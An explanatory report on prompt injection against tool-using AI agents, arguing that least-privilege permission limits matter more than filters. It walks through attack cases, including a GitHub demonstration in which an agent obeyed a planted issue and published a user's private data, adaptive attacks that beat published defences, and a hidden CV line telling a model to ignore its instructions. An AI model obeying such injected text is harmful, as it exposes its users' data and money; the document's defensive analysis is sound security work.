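# Least privilege and blast-radius limits as the main control against prompt injection

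## Prompt injection, least privilege and how damage is counted

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the text changes what the model does. The name dates from 2022. Developers have since connected models to email accounts, code repositories and payment systems, so a successful injection can now move data or money as well as make an answer wrong.

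No known defence stops prompt injection reliably. Security guidance therefore recommends that builders assume some attacks will succeed and decide beforehand how much a hijacked model could do. Builders can limit this by giving the model fewer tools, narrower credentials, less data and fewer ways to send data out. This approach follows the principle of least privilege, which computer security adopted in the 1970s. A component's blast radius is the worst damage it can do if compromised, given the authority it can reach.

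### Agents, tool calls and injected instructions

An agent is a language model that is connected to tools and credentials and chooses its own steps towards a goal. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request such as "send this message to this address". Ordinary software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing the next step. If a user asks an agent to deal with the morning's email, it may go through twenty such rounds without the user seeing any of them.

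Each round can bring in text that a stranger wrote. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public competition to attack agents, list emails, documents and code repositories among the outside sources that agents now process. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into such content and waits for an agent to read it. The attacker needs no account on the system and no direct contact with the agent. An agent that obeys is a hijacked agent, and the attacker chooses its next actions.

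The easiest way to see why a model would obey a stranger's email is to compare prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this comparison in order to warn against it. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into an SQL command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

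That remedy works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). It predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can train a model to give more weight to their instructions, or mark untrusted text with delimiters. Both measures lower the odds that a planted instruction works, but neither creates a boundary that software enforces. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security vendor Pillar Security, said at a conference in June 2026 that no reliable mechanism separates the privileges of system prompts, user queries and retrieved content.

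### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under which a program should have only the authority its job requires. Authority here means the operations on resources that a program can cause, directly or through its tools and credentials, and over-privilege is any authority beyond what the job requires. Designers can apply the principle without predicting how a program will go wrong, because a program that cannot delete a file will not delete it through a bug, an operator's mistake or an attacker's orders.

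Few organisations come close to least privilege, even with ordinary software. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% were over-privileged. Agents mostly run within these existing arrangements, with permissions designed for a person or a fixed program.

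An attacker can exploit a program's excess privilege by making it a "confused deputy", which Norm Hardy described in 1988. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Hardy's example was a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no right to touch the billing file named it as the destination for some debugging output, and the compiler wrote over the records.

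Hardy's compiler can be repaired by having it use its own permission for its own statistics and the user's permission for any file the user names. This repair requires the compiler to know whose request each action serves. An agent cannot reliably tell, because by the time it writes a tool call, the user's request and the stranger's email have both fed into the same prediction. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion but cannot remove it. The NCSC's advice to builders starts from this premise.

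### How often attacks succeed

Defences against prompt injection tend to look excellent in the papers that introduce them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and pushed the rate above 90% for most of them. (The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal.)

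The difference came from their method of attack. Earlier evaluations had mostly replayed a fixed list of known malicious texts or used generic automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used a program that repeatedly writes a text, tries it on the defended model, scores the outcome and uses the score to write a better one. They built versions using gradient methods, reinforcement learning and a genetic search in which a language model suggested the mutations. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

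Three of the twelve defences work through the wording of the prompt, and two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, mainly target prompt injection. Spotlighting uses delimiters to mark which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Detectors are separate classifiers that inspect text for signs of an attack. Three of the four tested let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

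MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, it raises an alarm, on the assumption that the content must have caused them. The search got past MELON 76% of the time without using any information about how it worked. With that information, the search found texts instructing the model to behave innocently whenever it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

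Many of the winning texts did not look hostile. One was a notice to the agent that, under a new company policy, anyone rescheduling a meeting must log the change by deleting a certain tracking file. A filter strict enough to catch that sentence would also catch a lot of ordinary office email.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker generous conditions, assuming large computing resources and, against the detectors, access to the detector's own confidence score. Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the adversary, so their results are less relevant to injection. The human results are harder to discount because the participants had limited information and feedback. On a subset of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. None of the twelve defences takes a tool away from the agent or narrows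 a credential, so the study provides evidence about persuading models but leaves open how well permission limits hold.

Models have improved a great deal since. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety document Anthropic published with the model, reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark replays 1,130 attacks from 28 scenarios in the firm's public competition. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest success rate for attackers within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

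OpenAI's next model closed part of that gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 2.0%, because OpenAI used a larger and partly newer collection of 1,810 attacks. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both companies' documents, is 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

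Both benchmarks replay stored attacks, a practice that Nasr and colleagues criticise. Anthropic cites their paper and adds tests with attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with models. The table covers models with extended thinking switched on. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, added safeguards |
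|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer's screen | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

"Solved" seems too strong a word for the zero in the last row, which prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what real attackers will try, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 2% of scenarios. Robustness in one setting also does not carry over to another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, a sibling model, succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in the browser without safeguards. In the models' favour, Anthropic points out that its test attackers get many attempts and can optimise against the test scenarios,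 while a real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with every try. In the coding test, however, Gray Swan's tool had refined its attacks on earlier models before it was used on Opus 5, so an attacker who trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

### Probability and loss

Small rates still matter when attempts are cheap. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt hijacks the agent, and *n* the number of attempts. If *p* stays the same and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the attacker fails every time with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

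1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A defence that cuts *p* to 0.1% lowers it to about 10%.

To turn this into damage, multiply by *L*, the worst loss that the agent's authority makes possible over the period:

expected loss ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] × *L*.

Multiplying *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds, by *L*, the most damage it could do, gives an upper bound on expected damage, since many successful attacks will do less than the worst. Filters, detectors and safety training aim to reduce *p*. Permission limits reduce *L* but leave the model as easy to fool as before.

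Some made-up figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose an agent could lose its owner $1,000,000. With a strong model (*p* = 0.1%) and 100 attempts, the bound is about $95,000. With a weaker model (*p* = 1%) and authority restricted so that the agent could lose at most $10,000, the bound is about $6,300. If the attacker sends 1,000 emails instead of 100, the strong model's bound rises to about $632,000, while the restricted agent's rises only to about $10,000. The attacker can easily raise *n* by sending more emails, but the owner controls *L*. However, the owner can only cut *L* as far as the job allows, and where the job requires dangerous authority, lowering *p* may be the only option left.

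The independence assumption is false in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an earlier Claude model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

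Anthropic's results for operating a computer's screen suggest the reason. The 0.54% for Opus 5 corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Roughly 7.5% of attempts worked in that scenario, so an agent in it faces a much higher risk than the average indicates. When *p* differs between scenarios, the true average chance of at least one success is lower than what the formula gives for the average *p*, because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* is concave in *p*.

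Other departures from independence favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure raises *p* with successive attempts, as the adaptive searches did. Attacks also transfer between models. Gray Swan's benchmark consists of texts that worked across several of them. A text that hijacks one company's agent may hijack the agents of every company using the same model, and the losses then occur together. The formula is best used to see how *p*, *n* and *L* trade off, not to forecast the number of incidents in a given year.

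### Counting authority in a GitHub assistant

To reduce *L*, a builder has to know what the agent can reach. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that works with GitHub, where developers keep code in repositories. The assistant connects through GitHub's tool server, which offers GitHub's functions to agents as tools and follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The user signs in with an older kind of access token whose scope (the operations and resources it permits) is broad. The token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that write, and they work on any repository open to the user.

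The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. (Issues are bug reports and requests, and anyone can file one on a public repository.) The task needs two read-only tools on that repository.

Parkinson and colleagues represent a permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as reading issues in repository A. An agent's effective authority is the set of all pairs it can exercise, including those it reaches through a credential or a tool server. Suppose the user can access 30 repositories and each tool performs one operation on any of them.

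| What the assistant holds | Pairs | Pairs that write |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 tools, 30 repositories | 1,200 | 480 |
| The 24 read-only tools, 30 repositories | 720 | 0 |
| All 40 tools, one repository | 40 | 16 |
| The two tools the task needs, one repository | 2 | 0 |

All but two of the 1,200 pairs are over-privilege for this task. The count is rough, since a real tool may perform several operations or act on something other than a repository. It also doesn't measure financial damage. Reading one private repository full of customer data may matter more than being able to comment on twenty public ones. Some of the worst outcomes also require a combination of permissions. For example, an agent can publish private code only if it can both read the code and write in public.

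Researchers had demonstrated that combination the year before. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent that used the GitHub tool server. Invariant Labs, a security company that sells monitoring products, set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Playing the attacker, its researchers filed an issue on the public repository. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* reproduces some of the wording, which reads like a clumsy suggestion from an admirer. The researchers praised the project, regretted that its author was so little known and proposed a remedy that began with reading the README file (the introductory page) of every repository the author had.

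They then played the user and asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. When the agent reached the planted issue, it followed the instructions, read material from the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the Pacman repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the existence of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

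Claude Desktop by default asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Nobody has tied this demonstration to a real victim. It matters because the attack used no bug in the tool server, and GitHub received valid requests under a valid token. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could access private data because it worked on the user's own account. The agent was a confused deputy, and the token's permissions limited how much damage it could do.

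Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a token with read-only access to the one repository would have prevented the attack. The table suggests that removing the 16 writing tools would have blocked the pull request, although the agent could still have pulled private files into its context. It also suggests that confining the agent to the Pacman repository would have kept the private files out of reach, but an attacker could still have used the agent to tamper with the game. Under each of these limits, the model reads the same issue and is just as likely to follow the instructions injected in it.

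The user may next ask for a fix to a failing build, which needs write permission, and may then ask about another repository. Parkinson and colleagues propose temporarily extending authority to handle such changes. They call this idea elastic least privilege and have not yet tested it.

### Harm that needs no tools

Some injections succeed without any tool call. David C describes a recruiting system in which a developer gives a model instructions to assess whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has added hidden text instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the recruiter receives a recommendation that looks like any other.

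Counting pairs does not help if the system can only read one document and return one answer, as its job requires, and has no access to email, databases or the internet. Such a system already satisfies least privilege, and the attack uses only the authority that the job requires. The same weakness affects any system that judges somebody else's text, such as one that summarises a contract or reviews a supplier's bid.

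The loss then depends on how the model's answer is used. A recruiter who reads the CV may notice that the candidate lacks the qualifications, and an undeserved interview wastes about an hour. If another program automatically sends invitations and rejections based on the score, the hidden text has caused those actions even though the model has no tools. Permission limits can constrain that program, for instance by requiring a person's approval for every rejection, but they cannot make the score correct.

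## What official guidance asks for

Security agencies and standards bodies agree that an agent should have only the authority it needs. They differ on how much to rely on this limit compared with other defences, and they mostly leave each organisation to decide how much authority is enough.

### Planning for an attacker who holds the tools

David C asks developers to plan for the worst case. He argues that once a model can call tools, a successful injection can do as much harm as "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs". (APIs are the interfaces through which programs call one another.) The developer of an assistant that reads a mailbox and sends replies should therefore ask what a stranger could do with the functions for reading and sending mail. The answer is an estimate of *L* in the formula above, and it ignores *p*.

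He concludes that developers should put more effort into "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system" than into keeping malicious text away from the model. A deterministic safeguard is ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same request, such as a rule that refuses any payment above £100, so an attacker cannot persuade it to make an exception. His list puts secure design before measures that make injection harder. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword a phrase in endless ways, and of products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

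Monitoring comes last, and permission limits can make it more useful. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. An agent with unlimited authority produces fewer failed calls because no permission check blocks them.

His post never uses the phrase "least privilege", and his category of deterministic safeguards is wider. It includes spending caps and hourly message limits, which restrict how an agent uses its authority without changing which operations it is permitted to perform. He also recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. He suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

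### The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* tells organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026.

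Privilege is the first of five groups of risks in the guidance, which calls strict adherence to least privilege "critical". It gives everyday examples of excessive privilege, such as a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings although it serves a single user, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

In one invented example, an organisation puts an agent in charge of approving purchases and corresponding with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection.

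The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners present this as a confused deputy case. Narrower permissions, such as letting the agent prepare payments but not release them, would have reduced the loss. Reviewing the permissions more often would have helped only if somebody had then narrowed them. Even a check before every payment could fail if it only confirmed that the procurement agent may approve payments, since that is true each time. To stop this attacker, the check would also have to cover who originated the request, or whether the amount and supplier match a real order.

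The agencies use the example of a customer-support agent to show why permissions should be checked at each invocation. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions and calls account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Each call needs its own check because whether it should be allowed can change after start-up. For example, if an administrator revokes a permission, the agent should not be able to rely on a decision stored before the change.

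In another example, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. This closely resembles Hardy's compiler. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, which would have prevented the deletion without interfering with the patch.

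All these scenarios are hypothetical. They illustrate how excess authority turns a small compromise into a large one, but they are not evidence of how often this happens or how much a given control reduces it.

The most specific recommendations are in the section on operating agents and in Appendix A, a checklist of security measures to have in place before deployment. Operators should limit an agent's privileges to "the minimum required for its task", issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use, and have a central policy service verify identity and authorisation for every request. The Appendix A checklist includes limiting entitlements to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and withdrawing extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends.

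The guidance mentions timeframes, which the count of operation–resource pairs in the GitHub example leaves out. A token that can write to one repository for ten minutes and one that can do so for a year each count as one pair, but an attacker who steals the second has far longer to use it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest phased deployment, which is harder to reconcile with least privilege because operators increase an agent's access and autonomy as they gain experience with it. This is a sensible way to find ordinary faults, but it provides weaker assurance against injection, because an agent that nobody has attacked will look trustworthy even if it is easy to hijack. Operators would need to attack the agent themselves before treating its record as a reason to extend its permissions. The agencies recommend such testing, including regular exercises aimed at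 agents.

They also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the procurement agent and makes several of their own controls largely unnecessary, such as requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval for high-stakes actions. Yet they say at the start that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Most likely, they would prefer organisations to keep agents away from important systems, and included the stronger controls for those that will not.

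### Requirements in standards and control catalogues

ETSI, a European standards body, has made the limit on permissions a formal requirement. Under Provision 5.1.2-6 of its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), developers and system operators "shall ensure" that an AI system's permissions on the other systems or data sources it interacts with "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". ETSI published the requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December, with the same wording for this provision. David C aligned his advice with the April version.

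In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an organisation that claims to conform has to meet this provision. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the European version and withdraw any conflicting standard. That deadline created no duty for companies that build agents.

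Permissions occupy a small part of the document. ETSI (2025) announced the April version as 13 principles with 72 trackable items. Both versions use the phrase "principle of least privilege" in provision 5.2.2-3, which is about separate environments for developing and tuning models and is mainly meant to contain training data. Under another provision, developers are to manage the risk from unneeded functions, such as image processing in a system that only uses text. Operators may also consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls.

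The GitHub demonstration shows a gap in Provision 5.1.2-6, which applies to developers and system operators. ETSI defines a system operator as a business or organisation that deploys or maintains an AI system, so someone who connects a desktop assistant to their own GitHub account with a broad token is probably an end-user. Operators must give end-users guidance on configuration, but the provision does not require end-users to choose a narrower token.

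ETSI wrote the first version for a wide range of AI systems. The four examples in its implementation guide are a chatbot, a fraud detector, a model provider and openly available models. None centres on an agent that chooses its own steps and holds several credentials. The guide does define "excessive agency" as a situation in which an AI system can make decisions or take actions beyond its intended scope, and ETSI lists it among the common threats.

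The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a much older provision. Control AC-6 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, limits access to what is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". It covers users and processes acting on their behalf, a description that fits most agents. Optional additions include periodic reviews of privileges and logs of privileged functions. NIST includes AC-6 in its baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact federal systems, but not for low-impact ones. An agent that does only low-risk work, as the six agencies advise, could therefore run on a federal system whose baseline does not require least privilege, though the system's owner can add the control.

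NIST has begun adapting this material to agents. In August 2025 it proposed control overlays, which select and adjust controls from SP 800-53 for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on securing agents, and in February its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence issued a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. None of the three documents imposes a requirement. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues that existing NIST frameworks remain relevant but need extending for agents.

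OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for language-model applications and attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Its example is an assistant that should summarise incoming email but uses an extension that can also send messages. An injected email could make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The developer can choose an extension that only reads mail, sign in with a read-only credential, or require the user to review and send every message.

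The first two remedies remove authority, while the third keeps the sending function but requires a person's approval. OWASP's later list for agentic applications calls this third concern "least agency", which means avoiding autonomy that a task does not need. A builder can satisfy least privilege and still violate least agency. For example, an agent may need permission to issue refunds but not need to issue them unsupervised.

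### Default-deny at the tool call

Industry guidance from September 2026 goes further than the official documents in ranking its controls. It ranks default-deny at the tool call as the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote the guidance with three AWS specialists. Help Net Security reports on it in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, and Rittenhouse describes it in an AWS post as a chapter of the e-book *Agentic Security: Detection and Response at Machine Speed*.

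Under default-deny, software outside the model checks each proposed call against a policy and refuses it unless a rule permits it. A deny list permits every call that no rule forbids. If someone forgets to write a rule for a tool, default-deny blocks the tool, and a user will probably complain. With a deny list, the tool works for everyone, including an attacker, and the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

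The practical argument for the ranking is that a check that runs before each call doesn't have to wait for behavioural data or react faster than the agent acts. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect anomalies, and Help Net Security points out that the highest-risk agents are running during that month. Rittenhouse and Johnson also measure exposure in "attack surface minutes", the time for which a vulnerability remains exploitable, although an agent can act in milliseconds.

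Default-deny determines what happens when no rule applies. The agent's authority depends on how many rules there are and how broad they are, so a default-deny policy can still fall short of least privilege. In the GitHub example, a policy with a separate rule permitting each of the 1,200 pairs would be default-deny and would block nothing in the attack. The chapter also recommends that an agent be unable to retrieve any record that its user could not open in the normal application. This doesn't ensure least privilege either. It protects other people's data from the user, but in the GitHub demonstration the private repositories belonged to the user.

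Rittenhouse and Johnson address that case better. They advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. The GitHub assistant had all three. They also recommend sending high-impact actions to a person regardless of any confidence score, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. If a model produces that score, relying on it for low-impact actions is hard to reconcile with their statement that "The model is never the control".

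AWS has a commercial interest in this ranking. It developed Cedar, one of the two policy tools that the chapter recommends, and offers a gateway that blocks every tool call unless a Cedar policy permits it. The gateway checks only the tool traffic that passes through it, so an agent that can reach the same service by another route would escape the check. AWS's interest does not make the ranking wrong, and David C of the NCSC, which has no such product to sell, had put constraints on action ahead of content filtering nine months earlier.

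### How much is the minimum?

Most of these documents define how much authority to allow in terms of something else, such as a task, role or function. The last column of the table shows what each one uses.

| Source | Addressed to | Force | Main objects limited | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David C, NCSC | Security professionals and developers | Advice | Actions available through tools | What the owner could tolerate an attacker doing |
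| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Recommendations | Privileges, tools, credentials, duration | The minimum for a task, a set of approved tasks or a role |
| ETSI | Developers and system operators | "Shall", for those claiming conformity | Permissions on other systems | What functionality requires |
| NIST, AC-6 | US federal agencies and others using the catalogue | A control in the moderate and high baselines | Access by users and their processes | What assigned tasks require |
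| OWASP, excessive agency | Developers | Recommendations | Functions, permissions, autonomy | What the application's intended operation requires |
| Rittenhouse and Johnson, in Help Net Security | Companies running or developing agents | Recommendations | Tool calls and retrieved data | What the policy allows, within the user's own access |

The minimum access an assistant needs can vary by a factor of hundreds, depending on the reference point. If the builder of the GitHub assistant describes its role as helping a developer with all their repositories, the builder can justify every tool in every repository, or 1,200 tool-repository pairs. If the approved task is to summarise issues in any of the 30 repositories, the assistant needs only the two reading tools in each, or 60 pairs. If the task is to summarise issues in one named repository, it needs two pairs.

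All three builders could claim to follow the joint guidance. The agencies refer to the minimum for "approved tasks" in the design section, for the agent's task in the operating section, and for "each role" in Appendix A. ETSI's functionality test is just as flexible, because the developer decides what the product is supposed to do and can expand its functionality to justify a permission. The required risk assessment may restrain this, since somebody has to write down why the agent needs the permission and what could go wrong, but it doesn't set a limit.

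None of the documents provides a unit for measuring authority or a procedure for showing that fewer permissions would have been enough. An auditor could more easily confirm that a risk assessment exists than that the permissions are minimal. Appendix A comes closest to a usable definition by naming resources, operations and timeframes, which a builder can at least list.

### Whether least privilege comes first

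The NCSC post and the SANS and AWS chapter both support making limits outside the model the main defence. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives less support. They warn organisations against "reliance on a single security mechanism" and list over a hundred practices without ranking them. In their conclusion, they name governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight as essential prerequisites, but not permissions.

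These positions are more compatible than they look, because a builder can use several defences and still rely on one to limit the worst losses. The warning against relying on a single mechanism is most persuasive when the permissions themselves contain mistakes. For example, a forgotten administrator token can undo a careful policy, and a filter or an alert might then be the only defence left.

Additional layers help less when they share a weakness. The joint guidance includes having a second agent check new tasks against policy and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. If those agents read the same malicious text, or a summary influenced by it, the attacker may compromise them all. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, and the results give little reason to expect another model to be a reliable check. A rule in ordinary code can also be wrong, but for different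 reasons, such as an administrator's carelessness.

The stronger objection to putting least privilege first is that an agent may need a privilege that exposes its owner to an unacceptable loss. An agent that pays suppliers needs authority to make payments, so even if it has no other privileges, a hijacker could still empty the account. A cap on payments or a person's approval can limit that loss. The six agencies recommend requiring approval for actions where an error would be serious, including some that send data out of the network. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Approval can still become a formality, as it did for the users who clicked "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop.

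David C's test of tolerable risk therefore comes before the question of minimum permissions. If even the smallest workable set of permissions allows a loss the owner cannot accept, the owner has to limit how the agent uses them, change the task, or not use the agent for it. The six agencies' restriction to low-risk tasks is a cruder version of the same test that an organisation can apply before anyone has written a policy.

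## Limiting tools and what can be passed to them

The enforcement point is the software that checks each tool call against a default-deny policy before the call runs. Builders can add both without retraining the model or changing the service behind the tool.

### From request to execution

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay supplier invoices, and a user asks it to pay the March invoice from Halden Print. Before any money moves, the model reads the invoice and writes a request that names the tool `send_money` and supplies two arguments, a recipient and an amount.

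The program that runs the agent parses the request and passes it to the enforcement point, which finds the rules for `send_money`, checks the actual recipient and amount against their conditions, and allows or refuses the payment. If the payment is allowed, the program attaches the firm's bank credential and sends it, so the model never needs access to the credential. If the payment is refused, the program sends nothing to the bank. It may then stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message to the model in place of a result.

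As with AWS's gateway, an agent can bypass the check if it has another route to the bank, such as a browser tool that is already logged in. Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". The enforcement point must also check the same values that the tool will use. A rule that allows any path beginning with `/invoices/` also allows `/invoices/../payroll.csv`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder", unless the software works out the real path first.

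Builders can set limits at three depths:

- **Visibility:** which tools appear in the list that the model reads.
- **Permission at this step:** whether the agent may call a tool now, for instance sending money only after it has opened an invoice.
- **Arguments:** which recipients, file paths or amounts the agent may pass to the tool.

Hiding a tool from a model does not by itself prevent its use. The model can still try to call a tool missing from its list, perhaps because an injected email supplied the name, so the software must also refuse such calls. Limits on a tool's arguments take the most work to write, but they matter most for the tools the job requires. An agent that pays invoices needs `send_money` every day, and hiding the tool until an invoice arrives would not stop a payment to a thief's account.

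### A policy for a payment tool

A short policy for the invoice agent might read:

```
allow   read_file    when path is inside /invoices/
forbid  send_money   when amount > 500
allow   send_money   when recipient is HALDEN-PRINT or NORTHGATE-POWER
refuse  everything else
```

Suppose someone has hidden a note in one of the invoices. The table shows how the policy handles one payment the user wanted and two ordered in the note.

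| Payment | Over £500? | Recipient on the list? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| £180 to Halden Print, as the user asked | No | Yes | Runs |
| £180 to the attacker's account | No | No | Refused, since no rule allows it |
| £480 to Northgate Power, which the user did not ask for | No | Yes | Runs |

The policy stops the theft in the second row, however persuasive the note was. It lets the third payment through because it doesn't record what the user asked for today. A tighter policy, written for this one task, would allow only a £180 payment to Halden Print, but a person or a system would then have to write a new policy for every request.

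The user's request often leaves out the values that a tight policy needs. *ROPE* (2026) compares rules about where an argument's value may come from, using GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, on a benchmark called AgentDyn. When every value had to come from the user's request, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 18.3% of its tasks. When the rules allowed any value that already existed in the environment, the agent completed 35.0% of its tasks, but attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time. When the rule was chosen to suit each request, the agent completed 36.7% of its tasks and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. Even the best completion rate is low, so the experiment is better evidence of the drawbacks of a uniform rule than of what a good agent could achieve.

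### AgentDojo and the tool filter

Much of the evidence on tool limits comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has user tasks and attacker goals. The bank has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and nine goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 144 test cases for the bank and 629 overall.

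In each case the attacker's text sits in content that the agent will read while doing the task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the user and the attacker each got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might also work on the judge.

A tool filter, one of the defences tried in 2024, limits only which tools the agent can see. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model is given the user's request and the full list of tools, and picks the ones it will need. The agent then works with only those. If the user asks for a summary of some emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading mail but not the one for sending it.

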